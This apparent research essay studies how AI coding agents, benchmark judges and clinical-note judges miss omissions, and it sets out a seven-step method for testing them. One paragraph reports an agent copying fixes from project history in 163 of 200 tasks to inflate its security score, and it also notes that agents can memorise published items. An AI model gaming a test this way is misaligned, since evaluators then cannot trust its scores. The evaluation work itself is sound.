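The spring results fit the prediction that models could get much better at writing working code without getting much better at making it secure. The September results fit it less well because the newer models are more capable and also write more secure code. Still, more than half of their working solutions have the old vulnerability or a similar one.

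Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates the cost of reviewing an agent's patches for security. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. The functional tests don't show which 67, so someone has to read all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, this would cost $7,800, compared with $672 to run the model. A company that sells security tools has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound if the half-hour estimate is right.

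The leaderboard can't establish Haynes's further claim that a passing test suite "tells you nothing about security", because it counts security only among solutions that work. Checking the claim would also require knowing how many of the failing solutions were secure. Insecure code is also probably less common in ordinary work, since every SusVibes task involves a feature that a human team once got wrong.

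### What the league's scores count

The scores combine omissions with other errors. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a clear omission in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The old code served its error log through a route with no login check, so anyone on the network could read it. While reading the surrounding code, Fable 5.1 found that files on such routes bypass the check, and it built a protected page instead. In another task, from the Vyper compiler, both necessary steps were present but in the wrong order, which caused the vulnerability. The functional tests passed there too.

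Agents could also get the answer without working it out. In an early run, SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 copied fixes from the project's history in 163 of 200 tasks, which raised its security score from 1.5% to 64%. Endor Labs now removes such cases, along with fixes that a model appears to have memorised. If memorised fixes counted, Opus 5 would lead the ranking with 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 41.3%. Compagna (2026) reports no confirmed cheating by GPT-6 Astra.

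Some security tests rejected good code. One required an error message to contain the words "Spaces are not allowed", so a solution that blocked the same attack with a different message failed. Endor Labs found 21 tasks with such overly strict tests and excluded them from the scores, leaving 179.

The small differences at the top of the table are not reliable. Endor Labs puts the uncertainty at two to three percentage points, and each model attempted each task once. The software around a model can make a larger difference. Endor Labs reports a security score of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor and 19% in Claude Code.

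### Finding a deleted line

The league tests whether models write secure code, but not whether they notice a gap in something they read, which an AI reviewer has to do. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *AbsenceBench*, using a very simple task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, gave a model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this perfectly.

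The 14 models tested often failed to identify deleted lines. They were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2, and GPT-4o scored 42.0. Code changes were hardest, with no model scoring above 40. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for review because a finished artifact may lack only one or two important things.

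Fu and colleagues then had three of the models look for inserted lines instead of deleted ones. The models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code changes. On average, they scored about 57 points lower when they had to find deleted lines.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so a model could recognise them as foreign to a poem, and even more easily to a piece of code, without comparing the two versions. Inserting other lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

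The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models select relevant parts of a text. Attention can select an inserted line because it has a position in the text, but a deleted line leaves no position to select. To test the idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

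The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help any reader, including a person. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis.

It is unclear how 2026 models would score. Letting a model reason at length improved the 2025 results by only 7.9%, but models have changed a lot since then, and an agent that can run programs could just compare the files. A perfect score would also be weak evidence that a model can review well, because a reviewer seldom has a complete original for comparison. Fu and colleagues warn about this.

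### Clinical notes with one known error

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in these notes. A doctor who reads the note months later usually wasn't at the consultation, so if the patient mentioned an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the note leaves it out, the doctor may prescribe the drug. An omission like this is harder to notice than a wrong statement, which the doctor can at least see and question.

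Companies often check these notes with an AI judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. To test whether judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes with known gaps. They first considered using notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations. They compared 98 of those notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections.

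They therefore built their own answer key. Models extracted the facts from each transcript, and other models audited the list. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, then made flawed copies that each differed from this clean version by a single error. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 293 of the evaluation pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by a panel of models. In most of the other attempts, some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

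### Paired discrimination

The researchers' main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the clean version, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses at random gets 0.50. One judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

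Fox and colleagues tested eight judges. Each checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, answered with a verdict or a score, and gave either one answer or eight combined answers. The judges' paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has only one note, with no clean version to compare it with. Under that condition, none of the eight judges could detect omissions at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The judge that flagged the highest share of notes with omissions flagged 42.3% of them, but it also flagged 32.1% of the clean notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

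The results for wrong statements have outside support. One of the judges scored 0.827 on such statements in a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. The omissions have no comparable outside labels, so those results depend on the researchers' own answer key.

### Rewording, voting and more reasoning

The obvious remedies helped little. Asking judges about completeness as well as accuracy raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05, as did asking for a score instead of a verdict. Combining eight answers raised it by slightly less. When judges flagged more of the flawed notes, they usually flagged more of the clean ones too.

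One judge, which the researchers' company already used in production, was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". It flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions when given that line, 13.1% when the line was deleted, and 25.6% when the line was replaced with a request to report omissions. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions. The request to report omissions was the only rewording that improved detection without raising the false-alarm rate, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

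The researchers also let an automatic optimiser rewrite the prompts. Its improvements on the practice notes disappeared on notes it had not used. However, the best prompt from an early search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. The judge could not follow that instruction properly because the researchers had turned off its reasoning and limited its answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text).

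Those limits apply to all the results for the eight judges and make the judges look weaker than they could be. When the researchers allowed a plain judge to reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of notes. A Gemini judge, which always reasons to some extent, detected about 20% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of no more than 3.6%. The failure to detect omissions in single notes therefore depends partly on the model and its settings. But the gap between omissions and other errors remained, and it widened in the reasoning experiment because reasoning helped even more with finding added and altered content.

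### Listing the facts and checking each one

Two methods worked better, and both replace the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without reading the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes doubtful or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity.
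3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and three of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). The second method uses the optimiser's prompt in a single call, this time allowing the model to reason. By majority verdict of three runs, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. Individual runs detected slightly more omissions but flagged up to 9.8% of the clean notes. A single call costs about 5 cents per note and the pipeline about 45, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the single call gives only a score.

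The list explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict for each fact, reached 0.786. One missing fact among 38 lowers an average by less than three percentage points, so it can easily go unnoticed in an overall score. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts detected 2.7 times as many omissions as an average did.

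The formula for the value of a passed test also applies to these judges. Suppose 30% of notes lack an important fact.

| Judge | Detection | False alarms | Chance of an omission after a flag | Chance after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 35% | 30% |
| Best judge that gives a verdict | 42.3% | 32.1% | 36% | 27% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 80% | 25% |
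| Single call that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 72% | 22% |

A flag from either of the last two methods is good evidence that something is missing, but a note without a flag is only slightly more likely to be complete than before the check. A clinic could use these methods to find notes worth correcting, but not to confirm that a note is complete.

The pipeline's average is also poor at detecting additions and alterations, a weakness the single call does not share. Its paired discrimination on them is 0.66, because an invented fact doesn't reduce the number of real facts in a note. A company that used the pipeline would still need an ordinary judge for wrong content.

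### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when someone removes the main statement of a fact but a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single call flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

Fox and colleagues argue that such a note is still missing something, because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases they built. A doctor who looks for a finding in the examination section would not see it there, even if the assessment mentions it. This argument is persuasive for readers who consult one section, but less so for those who read the whole note. In 37 of the 61 cases, the fact survived in the assessment and plan, where many doctors would presumably look.

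Similarly, in code, a judge that looked only for a login check in DryRun's racing game could find one and miss the unprotected WebSockets.

### Real notes and incomplete answer keys

The detection rates changed when the researchers tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which a review panel had found nothing wrong. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out many minor facts, so a threshold that suits carefully repaired notes flags too many real ones. With a stricter threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

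Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because the panel could have missed omissions too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had the same problem when it tested whether AI reviewers notice that an answer relies on a document no longer in force. The reviewers did no better than a simple lookup in the register that the researchers supplied. But the experiment counted every complaint about a "correct" answer as a false alarm, even though many of those answers omitted a clause that also affected the outcome, so a reviewer would have lost marks for pointing out the missing clause.

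### Physicians, and the researchers' own interest

People may not share the AI judges' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is only suggestive, because the task and material were different and Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison of their own. The best AI methods detected a similar share of omissions in the clinical notes, so the experiment does not show that physicians are better at finding them.

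The lead author works at Composo, a company that sells evaluation of AI systems, and the production judge with the line about omissions was Composo's own. The researchers published an unflattering result about their own product, which counts in their favour. But the finding that ordinary judges fail and more elaborate ones do better is also useful to Composo's business.

Another concern is that the pipeline resembles the method that produced the benchmark, since both list facts from the transcript. The researchers partly address this with a separately written fact-checking method, which scored about as well as the pipeline in paired discrimination. A physician who reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge also sided with the pipeline every time. The physician did not know which judge had reached which conclusion, but was a co-author of the study.

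### Reviewers of answer keys

The same asymmetry appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind SecureVibeBench) studied models that write answer keys and tests for other AI systems. The researchers put errors into answer keys and asked models to review the keys. The models detected a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, detection was 30 percentage points for extra answers and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure was not clearly above zero. The researchers limit this result to their review conditions, so stronger models or different instructions might narrow the gap.

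The researchers' explanation resembles the one in the clinical study. A reviewer can see an extra answer on the page and challenge it, but has to redo the writer's work to find a missing one. If reviewers mostly delete what looks wrong, each round of review could leave the key less complete.

In the same study, models that could judge fairly well whether a program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests often enforced requirements that weren't in the specification. An agent that writes its own tests could therefore change good code to meet a requirement nobody set, and still have no test for a safeguard it forgot.

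The models were much worse at producing a complete list than at judging one item at a time, which is a problem for any method that begins with a list. How serious the problem is depends on where the list comes from. When the rule for inclusion was simple and explicit, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap once it could reason before answering. In the clinical study, the transcript contained the facts, and the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 that human authors had written down for the same consultations. A two-line request for a web application does not state which safeguards the application needs, so a model asked to list them may leave out the same ones that the coding agent did.

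## How to build a test for omissions

A test for omissions needs a list of required items that does not come from the agent, and a way to check each item once the artifact is in use. The procedure below has seven steps. None of the studies described so far combines all of them. The example used throughout is invented.

An agent receives this request: "Build a web app where people can sign up, write notes and share a note with another user by email. Put it online and publish the code." The agent keeps the notes in a Supabase database and the code in a public GitHub repository.

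### Listing what others will fill in

Before running the agent, the researcher lists the properties that a platform, the law or a reader will fill in if the agent leaves them out, and looks up the default for each. The list needs a date, because defaults change.

| Property | What fills the gap | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the notes table | Supabase | Nobody under the new default, anyone under the old one |
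| Which notes a role with access can read | PostgreSQL | All of them |
| Who can run a new database function | PostgreSQL | Every role |
| Who may reuse the code | Copyright law | Nobody without permission, as far as a person wrote it |
| Who wrote the code | Readers of the repository | A person |
| Who can see a note | Users of the app | Only the writer and the people they chose |

The table is most useful where two rows conflict. For example, a user who sees no warning assumes a note is private, but a database that grants access and has no row-level security will send the note to anyone.

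Safety engineers also have to look for things that are absent, and two of their methods help to find missing rows. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the process industries. Under the international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team divides a system into parts, states what each part should do, and then applies a set of guide words, each of which names one kind of deviation. The summary of an earlier edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), includes "No" among the guide words. The US Department of Energy's *Table 4.14 Guide Words for HAZOP Studies* (2004) defines the equivalent "None of" as "Negation of Intention" and gives an omitted process step as one example.

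In the notes app, sharing should let one named person read one note for as long as the owner wishes. Negating each part of that sentence gives four questions. Can someone other than the named person read the note? Does sharing one note expose the others? Can the owner end the share? Does the app check that the person sharing the note owns it?

The other method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a control action, such as a command to brake, can be unsafe. The first is not providing it, as when an automatic braking system does not brake while an aircraft is rolling after landing. The others are providing it when it causes harm, providing it at the wrong time, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

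Each STPA entry must name the controller, the type of failure, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. For the app, one entry could read: "The database does not refuse a request to read a note when the requester neither owns the note nor has a share, which exposes private notes." Stating the context helps keep the list short, because the same failure is harmless if the owner has made the note public.

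The other types of failure also apply to the app. An access rule can come too late if the agent loads real notes before writing the rule, and a share can last too long if it continues after the owner withdraws it. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but that claim covers only the ways a given action can be unsafe, so an analyst can still forget an action.

STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it includes an unsafe action even if another safeguard should prevent the harm. The same rule is sensible here. An item that the platform supplies today should stay on the list, marked as platform-supplied, because the platform may change or the owner may move the app.

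*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes STPA for advanced AI systems, but it is unclear how many omissions STPA or HAZOP would find in generated code. IEC recommends using HAZOP in addition to codes of practice, not in place of them. The same seems right for omission tests, since the guide words suggest what might be missing and a standard gives a reason to require it.

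### Deriving the items and freezing the list

In the second step, the researcher turns the candidates into required items and gives each one a basis that someone else can look up. SOC 2's criteria can be the basis for most of the app's items, though each item is an interpretation of the criterion beside it.

| Required item | Basis | Applies if |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger cannot read private notes | CC6.3, least privilege | The app stores private notes |
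| A user can read only their own notes and notes shared with them | CC6.3, least privilege | The app has accounts |
| Only a note's owner can share it | CC6.3, least privilege | The app has sharing |
| A closed account can no longer read notes | CC6.2, disabling old credentials | The app has accounts |
| The app accepts only encrypted connections | CC6.7, protecting data in transit | The app is online |
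| Login cookies carry protective flags | CC6.7, protecting data in transit | The app uses login cookies |
| The app records who shared which note | CC7.2, monitoring | The app has sharing |
| The user knows who may reuse the code | Copyright law | The agent publishes the code |

The researcher freezes this list before any output exists, as Vanta did with its checklists. A researcher who has seen the outputs may be tempted to add an item because a model missed it, or to drop one because every model missed it. A separate frozen list covers errors of commission, such as a secret key in the page's code or a rule that lets everyone read every note.

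The last column of the table needs as much care as the first. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, one login service scored 89% when an irrelevant cookie item counted as a failure, but would have scored 96% under a different convention. Neither convention is clearly wrong, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the scores.

Writing down predictions also helps. Two of Vanta's seven original predictions were wrong, and one of those failures led to its revised hypothesis about which safeguards models add unprompted. Without the written prediction, that result could easily have seemed expected.

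### Running the agent

The third step is to give the agent the request several times, in a neutral and a directed version, starting from an empty folder and from an established repository.

The directed version could add, "The notes are confidential, and the app is subject to SOC 2." A researcher with enough money could test each half of this sentence separately, which Vanta did not do with its similar sentence. Testing different wordings of the same request would also help, since one phrasing may work unusually well.

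The established repository could hold an existing app whose other tables already have sound access rules. Vanta proposed this kind of comparison but did not run it. Agents tend to copy the code around them, so a badly secured repository would be a useful third setting. The repository's history must not contain a finished version of the feature, or the agent may copy it.

Each run should start in a fresh session from the same clean copy, and the runs should be in random order, as in the experiment by Ong and Vikati. The record should include the model that answered, because a service can pass a request to a different model from the one requested.

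Five runs in each of the four combinations make 20, which is enough to reveal strong habits but not to measure rates closely. If an agent omits an item 63% of the time, three runs in a row will still include it about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. An item that appears in all three runs may therefore be missing quite often in use. The omission rate that would go undetected equally often is 45% with five runs and 14% with 20.

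Checking the results will probably take more work than running the test. Vanta estimated that using three programs per combination instead of one would raise the number of expert judgements in its original design from 216 to 648. A test that checks eight items in each of twenty runs needs 160 judgements.

### Questioning the finished app

The fourth step is to measure the effective state. For configuration files, the researcher first has the relevant tool work out each value. Terraform, for example, can fill in variables, resolve conditions, and produce a plan that shows the settings it will apply. Vanta recommends scoring such output instead of the source text, and checking a scanner's passes as carefully as its failures.

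The researcher then runs the app with invented data. Alice has three notes and has shared one of them with Ben, who has two of his own. A stranger, Ben and Alice each request every note directly from the Data API, because the app's page may add a filter that hides a missing rule. The table shows how many notes each receives, assuming both Supabase roles have a grant unless otherwise noted.

| Access rules | Stranger | Ben | Alice |
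|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No grant | Error | Error | Error |
| Row-level security off | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Row-level security on, no rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users may read only their own notes | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Any signed-in user may read everything | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Testing only as the stranger would detect just two of the five faults. It would miss the last one, which lets anyone who creates a free account read every note. Ben, the second user, is the most informative part of the test because his result differs from the intended one in all five cases.

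Ben should also try to edit, delete and share one of Alice's private notes. PostgreSQL may report no error when it blocks a change by hiding the row, so the researcher must then check the table with administrator access. Ong and Vikati ran their destructive tests on a fresh database to keep one test from affecting the next. Their scripts also had fixed pass conditions, so the results did not depend on an AI judge.

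The researcher cannot settle every item from the requests alone. They have to read the repository and the agent's final message to find out whether the user knows about the licence, and have to look for a record after sharing a note.

### Deleting something on purpose

Checking apps by hand is practical for 20 apps but not for thousands, so a company might use an AI judge that reads each app's code and flags those with something missing. The fifth step is to test that judge, or any other checker, on apps whose omissions the researcher already knows.

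A deletion test starts from an app that has passed every check in the previous step. The researcher copies it, removes one required item, and gives the copy to the checker. The share of altered apps that the checker flags is its detection rate. The researcher also gives the checker the unaltered originals, because otherwise a checker that flagged everything would appear perfect. The share of originals that it flags is its false-alarm rate.

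Programmers use a similar technique, mutation testing, to evaluate their tests. They make small changes to a program and see whether any test fails. One such change, statement deletion, removes a single statement. If every test still passes, either the tests do not check what the statement did, or the statement made no difference.

Statement deletion can remove any line, whereas a deletion test removes an item from the frozen list. That item may be one setting, several functions or a whole file. Mutation testing usually starts from the program under test, so if the agent never wrote an ownership check, there is no check to delete and the results will not reveal the gap. A deletion test must therefore start from a complete app.

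Some deletions have no effect. If the app's server and its database both check who owns a note, removing one check leaves the note protected. Fox and colleagues had the same difficulty with clinical notes, where many facts appeared more than once. After each deletion, the researcher should repeat the requests from Alice, Ben and the stranger, and keep the altered app only if the protection is gone. The app's ordinary features should also still work, because detecting a crash doesn't show that a checker can detect an omission.

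Traces of the deleted code can make the test too easy or too hard. A leftover comment about the ownership check would reveal the deletion, while a README that still describes notes as private might lead the checker to assume they are protected. Real agents leave both kinds of trace, so it makes sense to test with and without them and report the results separately.

To compare omissions with commissions, the researcher could insert a set of errors, for instance by replacing the correct access rule with one that lets any signed-in user read everything. The replacement should match the style of the rest of the code, so that the checker cannot identify it just because it looks out of place.

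Even in a good deletion test, the deletions may not resemble the omissions an agent makes naturally. The fact-checking pipeline of Fox and colleagues flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each note made for the benchmark. So the test also needs a random sample of the agent's own apps, checked by hand.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Suppose the AI judge reads 1,000 apps and flags 80 of them, or 8%. This is not the share with an omission, because the judge misses some flawed apps and flags some sound ones. The flag rate combines the two groups:

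flag rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

As an illustration, assume a detection rate of 24.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, the figures for the clinical pipeline:

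(8% − 2.7%) / (24.6% − 2.7%) = 5.3 / 21.9 ≈ 24%

About 242 of the 1,000 apps would then have an omission, three times as many as the judge flagged. The judge would find about 60 of them and miss the other 182, and its remaining 20 flags would be false alarms.

With these error rates, the raw rate is too low when more than about 3.5% of the apps are flawed. Below that, it is too high, because false alarms outnumber missed omissions.

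These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The error rates come from clinical notes with one planted omission each, and nobody has shown that they hold for web apps. They did not hold for real clinical notes, where the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one. Putting those rates into the formula gives (8 − 22.4) / (51.7 − 22.4), or −49%, which is impossible. The researcher has to measure both error rates separately for each checker, kind of artifact and setting.

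*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) changes this correction's result to zero when it is negative. In an omission test, a zero could lead a reader to believe that nothing is missing. It would be safer to report that the error rates do not fit the apps, or that the sample is too small to tell.

The 24% is also imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in all three measured rates. With 80 flags in 1,000 apps, 72 detections in 293 flawed notes and 3 false alarms in 112 clean ones, the interval runs from about 6% to 37%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which depends on only three flags, so adding intact twins would help more in this example than adding deletions. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the effort.

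A larger difference between the two error rates would help even more. The formula divides by that difference, here 0.219, so any error in the numerator is magnified when the checker barely distinguishes flawed apps from sound ones. If the checker flags nothing, no correction can help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found this with a judge of AI agents' conversations that flagged nothing, a result compatible with many different true rates.

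*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. It measured detection for each pattern of defect, but the formula needed a rate for each turn of a conversation. In the notes app example, a checker might find 25% of missing items but flag 40% of the apps that lack something, because some apps lack several items. If the flag rate is measured per app, the formula needs error rates measured per app too.

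Reusing one set of error rates can also distort comparisons between groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that doing this for two models can reverse the result. When one AI judge marked biology answers, the difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's.

The same could happen with neutral and directed prompts. Suppose 24% of the apps in each group have an omission, but the checker detects 40% of the omissions in the directed group because that group's code is tidier. With the same false-alarm rate, it would flag about 11.7% of the directed group. If the researcher corrected that figure using the neutral group's error rates, they would estimate the directed group's true rate at about 41%, and the added sentence would seem to have made the apps much worse. To avoid this error, the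 researcher needs to run separate deletion tests for each group.

### Reporting the kinds of gap separately

The sixth step is to report what happened to each item. The table gives invented results for five neutral runs in an empty folder. "Written" means the agent supplied the item, and "stated" means it left the item out and told the user.

| Item | Written | Supplied by a default | Missing | Stated | Inapplicable |
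|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access for strangers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits on other users | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing by the owner only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No access for closed accounts | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Encrypted connections | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cookie flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Record of sharing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reuse of the code | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

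A single score would depend heavily on how the researcher treated the last few columns. The agent wrote 10 of the 40 items across the five apps, or 25%. Leaving out the five inapplicable items raises this to 29%, then crediting the hosting service's encryption raises it to 43%, and then accepting the stated omissions raises it to 57%.

Stated omissions need a closer look because their consequences can differ. When the agent tells the user that it added no licence, nobody gains any rights while the user decides what to do. When it mentions that closed accounts still work, former users can keep reading notes until somebody fixes the problem.

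Commissions belong in a separate count. If one of the five apps contained a secret key in its page, the researcher would report one commission in five apps, however many items the app satisfied. Vanta kept the two counts apart for this reason. A rule that lets everyone read is also a commission, even though it may have the same effect as having no rule, because the agent needs a different correction in each case.

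### Changing the default

The last step is to repeat the test under a different default. For the notes app, the researcher could compare a Supabase project that has the new default with one that has the old grants.

There are two ways to do this, and they answer different questions. In one, the researcher installs the finished apps, unchanged, in both projects to isolate the platform's effect on the same files.

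However, an agent working in the new project sees the missing-grant error and may respond in a way that exposes the notes again. The researcher therefore also has to let the agent build the app from scratch under each default.

Suppose four of ten apps built under the old default expose their notes, and none of those four does when installed unchanged under the new default. If the agent builds ten apps under the new default and three expose their notes, the agent's repairs have probably undone much of the protection, though ten apps are too few to be sure.

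Legal and social defaults can change as well. A contribution with no statement about AI may be acceptable in one repository and break the rules of another, so the researcher could give the agent the same task in both.

### Clutter, learned items and unlisted gaps

One objection is that a long list rewards clutter. An agent could improve its score by adding every protection it knows, whether or not the app needs it, and leave the user with more code to maintain. A long list can also make a checker useless by causing too many false alarms. When Fox and colleagues tried a simple method that checked about 62 facts for each clinical note, it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

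The conditions in the frozen list reduce this problem, because an agent gains nothing by adding cookie flags to an app without cookies. To measure the clutter, the researcher could add a control task to which almost none of the items apply, such as a page that only greets visitors, and count any accounts, packages or settings the agent adds anyway. The report should also give the size of each app and the time the agent needed.

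Ranking the items by severity may also help, but only with written criteria. Fox and colleagues measured how well two AI models agreed when grading the importance of clinical details without a guide. The models scored 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another pair of models, using a written guide, scored 0.66.

Agents can also learn the items on a published list, either in training or from an instruction file. This is partly welcome, since an agent that has learned to restrict access to notes produces safer apps. But a high score would no longer indicate how the agent handles requirements it hasn't seen.

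The researcher can publish half the items and keep the other half private until the runs are over. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the private half at the start makes it possible to prove later that nobody changed it. If an agent satisfies 90% of the public items but only 50% of equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned the public items rather than the general habit. The private items need replacing after each release. Sending requests to the running app also makes superficial learning less useful, because an access rule that only looks right will not stop Ben from reading Alice's notes.

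The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will notice an omission missing from the list. Vanta's first danger list, for example, missed three serious defects.

Two people can estimate roughly how many required items they have both overlooked by writing lists independently and comparing them. Suppose one lists ten items and the other eight, with five in common, so that together they have 13. The second person thought of half of the first person's items, which suggests that the second list contains about half of all the required items. The total would then be about 16, with about three on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the two people's omissions are independent, and people with similar training tend to forget the same things.

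Somebody should also examine a few of the finished apps without any list, to look for items to add. Incident reports can supply more. New items belong in the next version of the list. The researcher can also check the old apps for them, as long as the report still gives the results under the original list.
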